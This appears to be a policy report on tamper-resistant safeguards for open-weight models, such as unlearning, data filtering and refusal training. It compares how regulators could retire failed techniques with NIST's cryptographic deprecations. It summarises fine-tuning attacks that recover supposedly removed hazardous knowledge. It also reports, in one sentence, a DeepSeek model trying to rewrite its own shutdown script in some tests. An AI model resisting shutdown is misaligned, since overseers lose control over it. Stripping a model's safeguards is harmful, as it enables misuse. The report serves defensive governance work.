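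The results were weaker on a more realistic test. With Google's Gemma 2 2B model and the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by about 5%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the results were weaker because they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. This is plausible, but testing it would require full-scale distillation.

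#### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning throughout pretraining. They removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made it worse at predicting medical text.

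The researchers then trained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in thousands of tokens. "Token filtering" removes individual medical words instead of whole documents, and the RMU column shows the results of applying RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
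|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1.03 billion | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

In the largest model, DETER required about 20 times as much further training as document filtering, and its advantage grew with model size. Adding RMU to a filtered model made little difference at any size.

However, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model, and far less than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text in general, which may come back sooner than the ability to answer expert questions. When they tested the two largest models on medical questions, DETER did better than document filtering throughout, but by the end of the longest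 attack it was no better than token filtering.

#### Better unlearning

Researchers are still trying to improve unlearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a method called FRP. The strongest attack recovered less knowledge after FRP than after any other unlearning method in the comparison, but the ranking of methods was less stable under weaker attacks.

Part of this evidence comes from TOFU, a test in which researchers teach a model facts about invented authors and then make it forget them. But in Deeb and Roger's experiments, two of the three unlearning methods worked much better on the made-up birthdays, which the pair had added by fine-tuning, than on facts the model had learned in pretraining. A method that does well on invented authors may therefore do worse on biology learned in pretraining.

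### Which techniques have failed?

Refusal training has failed as a safeguard for open-weight models. It can still be useful for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where users can't change the weights.

Current unlearning methods have failed to remove knowledge. The evidence is unusually consistent, since different teams have used several kinds of test to recover material that language and image models were supposed to have forgotten. This judgement applies only to the methods they tested, and a future method might do better. Some existing methods might still be useful as an extra layer of protection, as circuit breaking was when O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the answers in the prompt.

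TAR and RepNoise failed in a narrower sense, in that they didn't provide the resistance their developers reported, though they may delay some attackers. A rule that had accepted either technique based on its first paper would have needed correcting within about a year.

Data filtering has so far held up best for keeping scientific knowledge out of language models. It does remove knowledge, but the protein experiments show that the removal can be reversed with little effort when the missing data is easy to find. Filtering was also never suited to stopping a model from using information that someone gives it. Distillation after unlearning and DETER look promising, but their best results come from small models and from the teams that developed them. The history of TAR and RepNoise suggests waiting for outside tests before a rule names distillation after unlearning or DETER.

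Any of these results could also worsen over time. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker may soon have an AI model that can do the engineering needed to defeat a safeguard. Resistance would then depend mostly on the price of computing and data, so a safeguard that was expensive to undo when a regulator approved it could become cheap to undo without anyone discovering a new attack.

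## What do current AI rules and frameworks do when a technique they name stops working?

No binding AI rule appears to require unlearning by name. The EU's main text on the most capable models mentions data filtering only as an example, and a Chinese framework for open-weight models warns developers that unlearning tends to hide knowledge. The US federal government reportedly leaves American open-weight models out of its safety review. A developer who fully complies with a rule by using a discredited unlearning technique is therefore still mostly hypothetical. That could change if regulators start treating an example as a requirement, or if officials publish guidance listing approved methods.

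Several of these texts require developers to review their own safeguards, sometimes promptly. They do much less to ensure that anyone reviews the techniques the texts themselves mention. None seems to have an equivalent of NIST's public list, which changes an algorithm's status for everyone at once.

### Data filtering in the EU Code

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The Act states these duties broadly, and companies can choose to meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The duties themselves are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer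 Brown.

Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, requires companies that sign to use safeguards that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks. They must also take account of how they release the model. The measure's eight examples of safeguards include "filtering and cleaning training data", training a model to refuse certain requests, and holding back the weights at first. Unlearning isn't named, although the last example, a catch-all for emerging methods, could include it.

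The examples are a poor guide for open-weight developers. They include refusal training, which has failed for open-weight models. The chapter's example of data filtering covers removing text that might teach a model bad habits, such as misreporting its own reasoning, but not removing hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering seems to work less well for behaviour than for facts.

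However, a developer can't comply with Measure 5.1 just by picking a technique from its list. Refusal training is on the list, but a developer that released an open-weight model with no other protection against serious misuse would still break the measure, because a little fine-tuning would undo the training. The measure requires robustness and lists techniques only as examples, so the failure of one technique doesn't make the rule wrong.

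A drawback of Measure 5.1 is that it doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand or how much knowledge the model may regain. A developer and a regulator could look at the same tampering test and disagree about whether the safeguard passed.

### "State of the art"

The chapter's opening principles add that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". A company may use a less advanced measure if that measure can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", as quoted by METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

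A "state of the art" standard can follow the research without an amendment, because it is hard to call a method state of the art once several teams have broken it. But a new method can also look like the state of the art before anyone other than its developers has tested it. TAR could reasonably have been called state of the art in 2024, before outside researchers defeated it. A developer that reads "state of the art" as "newest" may end up with the safeguards that have had the fewest outside tests.

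The chapter also allows for replacements. If a company can show that another method is at least as safe and more efficient, it counts under the opening principles as an advance that deserves consideration for wider use. But the principles don't make anyone responsible for considering it.

The drafters were stricter about protecting model weights from theft. An appendix lists specific security measures as defaults, and a company that departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same objective, as under an equivalence clause. This rule matters little for open-weight models, because the security duties end when a company makes the weights public.

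### When a developer's safeguard weakens

Each company that signs the Code writes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces severe risks. Under Measure 1.3, it must reassess the framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One of the listed grounds is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". The words "likely to become" are useful because a company that sees an attack improving should act before the safeguard fails completely.

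Companies must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report must describe the safeguards and their limitations, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, or new research undermines the tests the company relied on, the company must update the report. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, including for models that haven't changed.

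Suppose a developer applies unlearning to an open-weight model and writes in its report that the case for release would fail if someone could easily recover the hazardous knowledge. A university team then recovers it in an afternoon. The developer must reassess its framework, revise the report, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. It would also struggle to justify releasing its next model with the same reasoning. This could all happen within months, whereas NIST's retirements took years.

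It could also take longer, because the developer only has to finish the report "within a reasonable amount of time" and is the first to judge whether the university's paper matters. If it disputes the paper, it might change nothing until the yearly reassessment. No shared list changes, so any other company that uses the same unlearning method has to find and assess the paper itself. The chapter lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, but neither works for weights that people have already downloaded.

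The Code does make such failures easier to discover. Companies generally have to give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If a developer has used unlearning, the less protected version may show how much the model knew beforehand, which evaluators need to know to calculate the recovered share. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

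These duties cover few companies; the experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can publish an open-weight model below that threshold without taking on any of these duties, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

### Who reviews the Code itself?

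In a statement issued with the final text, the same experts urged the Commission to publish the Code alongside a way of updating the chapter. They suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. Independent experts would take part, but a review wouldn't have to be as thorough as the nine months of drafting. The experts also wanted to allow emergency updates with immediate effect, "but only in very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

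The proposed two-year review cycle isn't one of the Code's commitments, which bind the companies that sign it but not the Commission. The AI Act tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice "as appropriate", but sets no date. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027.

Two years is a long time in this field, as the quick failures of TAR and RepNoise show. But the delay does limited harm while the Code names techniques only as examples, because developers still have to meet the general robustness requirement. It would do more harm if a future version of the Code accepted a named technique as sufficient. The failure of one safeguard might then be too routine to justify an emergency update, even if it needed a response before the next review. Guidance from the AI Office could fill that gap if it could withdraw techniques as well as explain them.

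Someone at the AI Office would also have to follow the research. The experts wrote that this was "nobody's job" in 2025, because the Office's staff constantly had urgent deadlines. They were writing about AI development in general, but the same shortage of staff time would make it hard to follow research on safeguards. They proposed a dedicated foresight unit and supported enlarging the AI safety unit to 100 people.

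### The ban on nudification systems

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and also covers video and audio. Mayer Brown explains that companies may not put a system on the EU market if it is intended to make such content or lacks "reasonable safety measures" to prevent it, and that people may not use a system to make it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

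The last of these prohibitions is binding, and its key phrase names no technique, so what counts as reasonable can change as people learn more. A filter that checks finished images may be a reasonable measure for a service that runs on the company's own servers, but it is harder to defend as the only measure in a package that people can download and modify. A developer might also need to remove sexual images from the training data or show that the model resists retraining.

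This flexibility means that until a regulator or court decides a case, a developer can't be sure whether filtering its training data is enough or whether it must also test what happens after someone else fine-tunes the model. It is also less clear how the duty applies to a developer that publishes only weights, because the ban covers AI systems and the Act treats a model as a component of a system.

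Companies will want guidance with examples of reasonable measures, but such a list could bring back the problem the drafters avoided. As passed in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to amend the Act's list of banned practices. That review wouldn't necessarily cover whether a recommended safeguard still works, so any guidance would need its own review.

### China's rules for services and open models

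China had not barred companies from releasing open-weight models as of August 2026. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), by a Stanford researcher, argues that the government is trying to encourage open models while maintaining control, and hasn't settled how to balance the two. China's rules for generative AI cover several stages of development, from training data to the online service.

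China's security standard for public generative AI services first appeared as TC260-003 in 2024, followed by a national version, GB/T 45654-2025. It includes keyword lists among its methods for filtering content, mainly unlawful content, including political content. Providers have to keep adding to these lists as people find new ways to phrase things. But updating a list is different from reviewing the technique, because a provider could keep its list current without anyone checking how much a keyword filter misses.

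Hazardous knowledge may get more attention. Webster thinks that if officials came to fear that open models could help someone make a biological weapon, they might still allow open releases. They could decide that existing safeguards, such as keeping key information out of the training data or training models to refuse, were enough. A rule based on that judgement would mandate those safeguards, including refusal training, which has been discredited.

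#### A framework that ranks the techniques

The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models. It is voluntary but more specific about techniques than the EU Code. It favours data filtering over unlearning, which it describes as obscuring hazardous knowledge without removing it. In research it cites, attackers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

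A developer who follows the framework therefore has little reason to rely on unlearning alone. The framework's warning is close to a NIST deprecation of an algorithm, except that it appears in a discussion of the evidence and has no date or formal status. A company could still use unlearning and say it follows the framework.

The framework also treats hostile fine-tuning as necessary in pre-release testing. It says evaluators should consider other attacks too, including editing the weights directly, merging the model with another and compressing it. This is sensible because a safeguard that survives fine-tuning may fail when someone changes the model in a different way. If testing shows that the risks are tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should restrict the release or open access in stages. If the model crosses one of the framework's red lines, the developer should suspend the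 release.

Under the framework, developers should retest affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method. These are all changes the developer makes, so a developer could follow this part of the framework while relying on a test that a new attack has made outdated. The framework also calls for continuous monitoring and for governance that adapts to new threats. It doesn't specifically require a new test when researchers break a safeguard, though that requirement would be easy to add.

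The framework states that a developer can do little about a model that is already public. If later evidence moves a released model into the highest risk category, others have to respond, such as the websites that host copies of it and the companies that build on it.

#### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks from its models. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidx, describes a system with three levels. DeepSeek assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

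- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it after its standard checks.
- **L2:** The model at least matches the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek has to analyse how close it comes to unacceptable harm, apply safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if its analysis finds a safety margin and it records that margin internally.

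The policy mentions filtering and cleaning pretraining data, later fine-tuning, and filters on DeepSeek's servers. For L2 models, the company is to prefer safeguards that still work after release. This is a good criterion because DeepSeek can test whether a technique meets it. If data filtering turned out to be easy to reverse, DeepSeek would have reason to prefer a different technique under the same criterion.

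DeepSeek also plans to test models without the filters that protect its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

But switching off the filters doesn't test whether the model resists tampering, and press accounts of the policy don't mention hostile fine-tuning. Without testing against hostile fine-tuning, DeepSeek could mistake suppression for removal.

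The same weakness could affect how the company deals with a model it finds too risky. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the news site ifeng, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capabilities. The report doesn't specify a removal method. Retraining on filtered data might remove the capabilities, but unlearning, which takes much less compute, would probably only suppress them.

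程 reports that DeepSeek will monitor public reports and research about a model after releasing it. This could alert the company to a broken safeguard. However, researchers often test a technique on another developer's model, as several teams did when they tested unlearning on Meta's Llama. DeepSeek would also need to follow research on the technique itself and have a rule for what to do with the results.

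Outsiders will find it hard to check these decisions. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, not fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. A margin could depend on a discredited technique without anyone outside the company knowing. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, legal and product. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). However, this is an internal policy that DeepSeek can change.

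### An unpublished review in the United States

In August 2026, Hess reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration had exempted open-weight models made by US companies from its new guidelines on frontier model safety. The review was supposed to be voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework behind it.

Because of the exemption, this review can't commit open-weight developers to a bad technique or push them towards a good one. The review still covers closed models, but the government keeps secret which safeguards it accepts, so researchers can't warn it when it relies on a broken one. NIST, by contrast, retired its algorithms publicly.

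California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer will revise it, including any criteria that trigger an update. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

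SB 53 doesn't prescribe data filtering, unlearning or any other way of making a model safe. A developer could name unlearning in its own framework, and would then have to review that choice within a year. But the law lets the developer decide what evidence should lead to an earlier update, and the developer could set a very demanding standard of proof. Because the framework is public, outsiders can at least compare it with the latest research and point out that a technique in it has failed.

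### Review and replacement compared

The table covers the rules and frameworks whose terms are public or described in the press. An "effectiveness trigger" is a provision that requires someone to act once a safeguard has stopped working, without waiting for a scheduled review.

| Text | Techniques named | Review interval | Effectiveness trigger | Replacement procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Data filtering, refusal training and others, as examples | 12 months for a company's framework; none fixed for the Code | Yes, when safeguards become or are likely to become materially less effective | Each company updates its own framework |
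| EU nudification ban | None; requires "reasonable safety measures" | Yearly for the list of banned practices | None explicit, though what is "reasonable" can change | None; companies choose their measures |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Recommends data filtering as one of several defences; warns about unlearning | Periodic, with no fixed interval | Partial; re-testing follows changes to the model or its release | None; developers choose their safeguards |
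| DeepSeek's policy | Data filtering, fine-tuning and server-side filters | None reported | Partial; the company monitors research on its released models | If risk is unacceptable: pause, change version or remove capabilities |
| California's SB 53 | None | At least yearly for a developer's framework | The developer sets its own criteria | The developer revises its framework and publishes its reasons |

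## How far does the comparison with cryptography hold?

An AI regulator could publish a list of approved and retired techniques, as NIST does for cryptographic algorithms, but this will work only if AI safeguards are enough like ciphers. They differ in several ways, though most of the differences are problems that cryptographers also face in milder form. The most serious difference is that nobody can withdraw or repair a model once its weights are public.

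In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker looks back on sixty years of setting computer security standards and testing systems against them, and calls the approach "at best a partial success".

### What would it mean to break a safeguard?

Cryptographers define what a cipher has to achieve before they argue about whether it does. In one common definition, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length and the system encrypts one of them at random. The cipher fails if an attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can identify the encrypted message noticeably more than half the time. This definition covers every attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers then measure a cipher's strength against the best known attack in bits, where *n* bits means the attack needs about 2^*n* operations.

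"The model doesn't know virology" has no agreed definition. It could mean that the model fails a set of questions, that it can't make use of a virology paper, or that it learns the subject no faster than a model never trained on it. A model trained on filtered data might learn virology that slowly and still make good use of a paper in the prompt. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether the safeguard had failed even if they agreed on every measurement.

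However, cryptographic strength is less certain than it seems. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) discusses public-key schemes, which let two computers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. For many of these schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question.

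Experts can disagree even about algorithms in everyday use. In December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to look for several unapproved algorithms in their equipment. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for public-key schemes, were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified larger curves.

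NIST retires cryptographic algorithms based on estimates like these, so an AI regulator wouldn't need certainty to retire a safety technique. It would still need an agreed way to measure failure, and a tampering test with a control is a reasonable candidate.

### A thin margin

The amount of protection is a bigger problem for the comparison than the definition. A longer key requires little extra computation from a cipher's users, so designers can make an attack far too difficult to carry out. AI developers have no similar way to do this. Even knowledge that a developer has fully removed from a model can take little effort to teach again.

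The margin is small when AI results are converted into bits. DETER's 20-fold advantage over document filtering is a little over 4 bits. Even a safeguard that raised an attacker's costs from $100 to $1 million would add only about 13 bits.

Wang's improved attack reduced SHA-1's strength by 17 bits, making collisions about 130,000 times easier to find, yet no one published a collision for years. The same reduction would take a hypothetical AI safeguard that cost a million dollars to break and make it breakable for about eight dollars. NIST can deprecate a weakened algorithm before banning it because the algorithm often still gives some protection for years. A single paper may show that an apparently sound AI safeguard is nearly useless, which leaves little time for a deprecated stage.

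### When no successor is ready

AES and SHA-2 were standards years before agencies had to stop using their predecessors. A regulator that retired current unlearning methods today would have no proven alternative for models already trained. Data filtering comes too late for those models, and distillation after unlearning still needs outside tests.

Cryptographers have also lacked ready replacements. NIST had agencies move from DES to Triple DES because AES wasn't finished, and it has a similar gap now. Its two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

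Around the end of November 2026, Anthropic published AI-assisted research that weakens the mathematics behind both standards (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The method doesn't break either standard in practice, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run". NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. However, the backup for key exchange, which doesn't use lattices, is still unfinished (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*). If attacks on lattices improved quickly, agencies might have to stop using ML-KEM before its replacement was ready.

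Cryptographers can at least gain time by using longer keys. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA may serve as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to post-quantum algorithms. Unlearning has no equivalent of key length. Developers can apply more of it, which made recovery harder in one experiment, but heavy unlearning can ruin the model's general abilities.

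On the other hand, an agency that sends secrets over the internet has to encrypt them somehow, while an AI developer without a working safeguard can keep the weights private and run the model on its own servers. That would lose the benefits of open release, but because the option exists, the lack of a replacement is a weaker reason to keep approving a broken technique in AI than in cryptography.

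### Swapping one part

A software maker can, in principle, replace a cipher in an update and leave the rest of the product alone, but an AI developer can't fix a trained model by refiltering its training data. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a filter's failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain from scratch. Filtering costs little compared with training, so retraining would account for almost all the cost of replacing a bad filter.

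Replacing an algorithm can also be a large project. *Intent-Based Cryptographic API Design for Cryptographic Agility*, a 2026 paper by IBM researchers Rameshan and Messmer, explains that programmers usually write their choice of algorithm into an application's code. To change it, an organisation has to find, edit, test and redeploy every affected program. The paper draws on an assessment of six widely used cryptographic interfaces, which programs use to request encryption. All six made programmers name a specific algorithm when they created a key, and none had an explicit way to move an existing key to a new algorithm while keeping its identity.

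In one proposed cryptographic interface, the program specifies only its purpose, such as making a signature, and a separate policy selects the algorithm. An organisation could then retire an algorithm by editing the policy. A drafter could write an AI rule in much the same way, putting the goal in the rule and the accepted techniques in a list that officials can change.

Some AI safeguards, such as unlearning and refusal training, are easier to replace than filtering because developers can redo them without retraining the model from scratch. However, these techniques are also the easiest to defeat by tampering.

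Large developers train new models regularly and can use a better filter each time, so the inflexibility of filtering is less serious for them. A small firm that builds on another company's weights has to wait for that company to retrain.

### Decades and months

New use of DES, Triple DES and SHA-1 ended or will end seven to eleven years after the first credible attack on each. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, according to NIST, past transitions took 10 to 20 years. By contrast, outside researchers defeated TAR within about a year of its publication.

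NIST's transitions took so long mostly because people had to replace equipment, not because NIST was slow to recognise that an algorithm was weak. HAWK's designers could withdraw it within a day because nobody had deployed it. If a regulator retires an unlearning method, this mainly affects unreleased models. Some developers will need notice because they have already started training, but they don't have millions of old devices to replace. A regulator could therefore follow the same steps as NIST with much shorter intervals between them.

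#### AI-assisted attacks on ciphers

AI is speeding up cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and similar schemes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA. One applies to forging signatures and the other to factoring keys, which means splitting the large number in a public key into the primes that produced it. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

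Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, describes a 3.5-fold reduction in the computation required and says one forgery takes four billion queries. That reduction takes less than two bits off an algorithm's strength. NIST's deadline for agencies to stop making signatures with 1,024-bit keys had passed almost thirteen years earlier. The retirement system worked well here because it removed the keys from approved use long before the new attacks.

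AI safeguards still seem to fail much faster than established ciphers, but the gap may be narrowing. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit test number, only 16 days after the previous record, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In early December, US agencies said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. If the gap is narrowing, long grace periods will become riskier in cryptography as well.

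#### Have the post-quantum dates moved?

In October 2026, NIST published its final plan for retiring public-key algorithms that a quantum computer could break (Moody et al., 2026). The plan keeps the main dates and both stages from the 2024 draft. The table combines these dates with deadlines from other parts of the US government.

| Systems | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | Use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
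| Federal high-value assets and high-impact systems | Use post-quantum key establishment | By 31 December 2030 |
| Federal high-value assets and high-impact systems | Use post-quantum signatures | By 31 December 2031 |
| Other systems that follow NIST's standards | Vulnerable algorithms become deprecated | After 2030 |
| Other systems that follow NIST's standards | Vulnerable algorithms become disallowed | After 2035 |

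The 2030 and 2031 deadlines come from an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026. Otto writes that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. But *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) and *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) describe the earlier dates as applying only to the more sensitive systems.

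NIST did change its plan for 2030. The draft would have deprecated only keys with 112 bits of strength, such as 2,048-bit RSA. The final version deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. The plan for 112-bit keys is less strict than NIST's older guidance, which had projected a complete ban from the start of 2031. NIST relaxed that guidance because it didn't want organisations to move to longer keys and then move again to post-quantum algorithms.

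The dates could still change. On 3 December 2026 NIST said it was urgent to re-evaluate its projections in light of AI's growing ability to analyse cryptography, and told organisations to speed up their transitions.

### Copies that nobody can recall

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do this because the models ran under its control. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which an attacker has no reason to install.

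Cryptographers have a similar problem with recorded data. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an eavesdropper stores encrypted messages today and waits for a quantum computer or a better attack to break them. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, according to Matishak and Martin. The sender can't re-encrypt the eavesdropper's copy, so encryption for a secret that has to last 30 years must withstand 30 years of new attacks. Similarly, a safeguard in published weights has to last as long as the model could do harm.

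A failed safeguard on a released model is worse than broken encryption in some ways. An eavesdropper has to record a message while it's being sent, but anyone can download a public model after its safeguard fails. A recorded message contains a fixed secret, which may lose its value, and the owner can sometimes limit the damage by changing an exposed password. A model can help a new person with a new project every time it runs, and the people at risk may have had no connection to the model.

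Models lose some of their importance as newer ones overtake them. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. But if newer models have better safeguards, an old model with a broken safeguard may remain the easiest source of dangerous help.

### Why legacy use means something different

Opening an old file under NIST's legacy use status doesn't give an eavesdropper another chance to copy the encrypted version, but running an old AI model can produce new harmful material, and each download puts another copy beyond anyone's control. In this respect, running the model is more like encrypting a new file than opening an old one.

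A regulator would have to decide which uses of an old model count as legacy use. It could let people keep running the copies they have, since it couldn't stop them all and most of their uses are probably harmless. It could treat further official downloads and new commercial products as new use, and not accept the retired technique as a justification for them.

New models built from the old weights should also count as new use. Like the bilingual model that had apparently forgotten Korean, they could carry hidden knowledge even if they do well on ordinary tests.

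### What can be done about released models?

The least expensive remedy is a public notice that lists the affected models, describes the failure and gives instructions for users. A company that offers one of these models through its own website could then filter prompts and answers or switch to another model. NIST's draft guidance recommends similar warnings about files protected by a weak cipher.

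A notice won't stop an attacker. It may show some people which models to attack, although this matters less if researchers have already published the attack. It may also fail to reach many of the people who need it. Casper and colleagues explain that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries. A firm may not know which model its product descends from.

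#### Action by hosting platforms

Websites that host model weights could remove an affected model or limit who can download it, and cloud companies could stop offering it. Casper and colleagues accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies keep circulating. Speed matters because people would download a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b another three million times if a platform took a month to remove it.

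A platform would also have to find copies that people had renamed, fine-tuned or merged with other models. Researchers are still working out how to trace a modified model to its source. Removal would inconvenience legitimate users too, including researchers who study why the safeguard failed.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A popular hosting platform might be one, since many casual users would give up if they couldn't find a model there. But a determined attacker could look for a copy on a file-sharing network or a platform in another country.

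#### A public list of affected models

A regulator could keep a list of released models that relied on a retired technique, much as NIST moves old cryptographic modules to its historical list. Each entry could name the model version and the technique, and give the date the technique lost approval. Government buyers, insurers and cloud companies could then refuse to use a listed model or ask for extra protection.

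To compile the list, the regulator would need to know which safeguards each developer had used. Casper and colleagues note that model documentation often leaves out basic facts, such as how much data the developer filtered. Modified versions of a model would be even harder to include, because their makers may not document them at all.

Federal agencies have had trouble preparing for post-quantum migration partly because they did not keep such records from the start. In October 2026, government auditors found that none of 24 major agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices, and that incomplete system inventories were one of the problems, according to EconoTimes. The June executive order calls for guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a record of the cryptography inside a product. An AI regulator could require a similar record of safeguards when a developer releases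 a model, before anyone knows which ones will fail.

Attackers can read a list, just as they can read a notice. The regulator could reduce the risk by leaving out instructions for breaking the safeguard, but hiding which models were vulnerable would make the list useless to buyers.

#### Stricter terms for successors

Regulators have the most influence over unreleased models. They could refuse to accept an earlier release as evidence that its successor is safe, and require new tampering tests of any model built from the old weights. If those tests showed that hazardous knowledge was easy to recover, the developer might have to train again on filtered data or keep the new weights private.

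These terms would not restrict the old model. They might even encourage some users to keep it, if its successor were less useful or available only through the developer's servers. Stricter terms could also punish developers for being open about their methods, unless the regulator applied them to everyone who had used the technique. They may still prevent more harm than trying to contain the old model, because its successors will probably be more capable and nobody has copied their weights yet.

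## What evidence should start a retirement, and who should decide?

A regulator can't warn users about a failed safeguard, or set stricter terms for the next model, until someone has decided that the safeguard failed. A rule therefore needs a trigger, a condition that obliges someone to re-examine a technique, and must specify who decides whether the technique has failed.

### Dates and events

A calendar trigger starts a review at fixed intervals, even if nobody has complained. Its main weakness is delay. If techniques fail at random times, a failed one waits half the interval on average for its next review, or one year under the two-year cycle that experts proposed for the EU Code. Reviewers can also be late, as NIST was with its hash standard.

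An event trigger starts a review when a specified event occurs, such as a confirmed finding that people can recover knowledge a technique was supposed to remove. This can be much faster than waiting for a scheduled review, but someone has to notice the event and accept that it counts. A serious public warning about Dual_EC_DRBG appeared in 2007, but NIST had no procedure that required it to respond.

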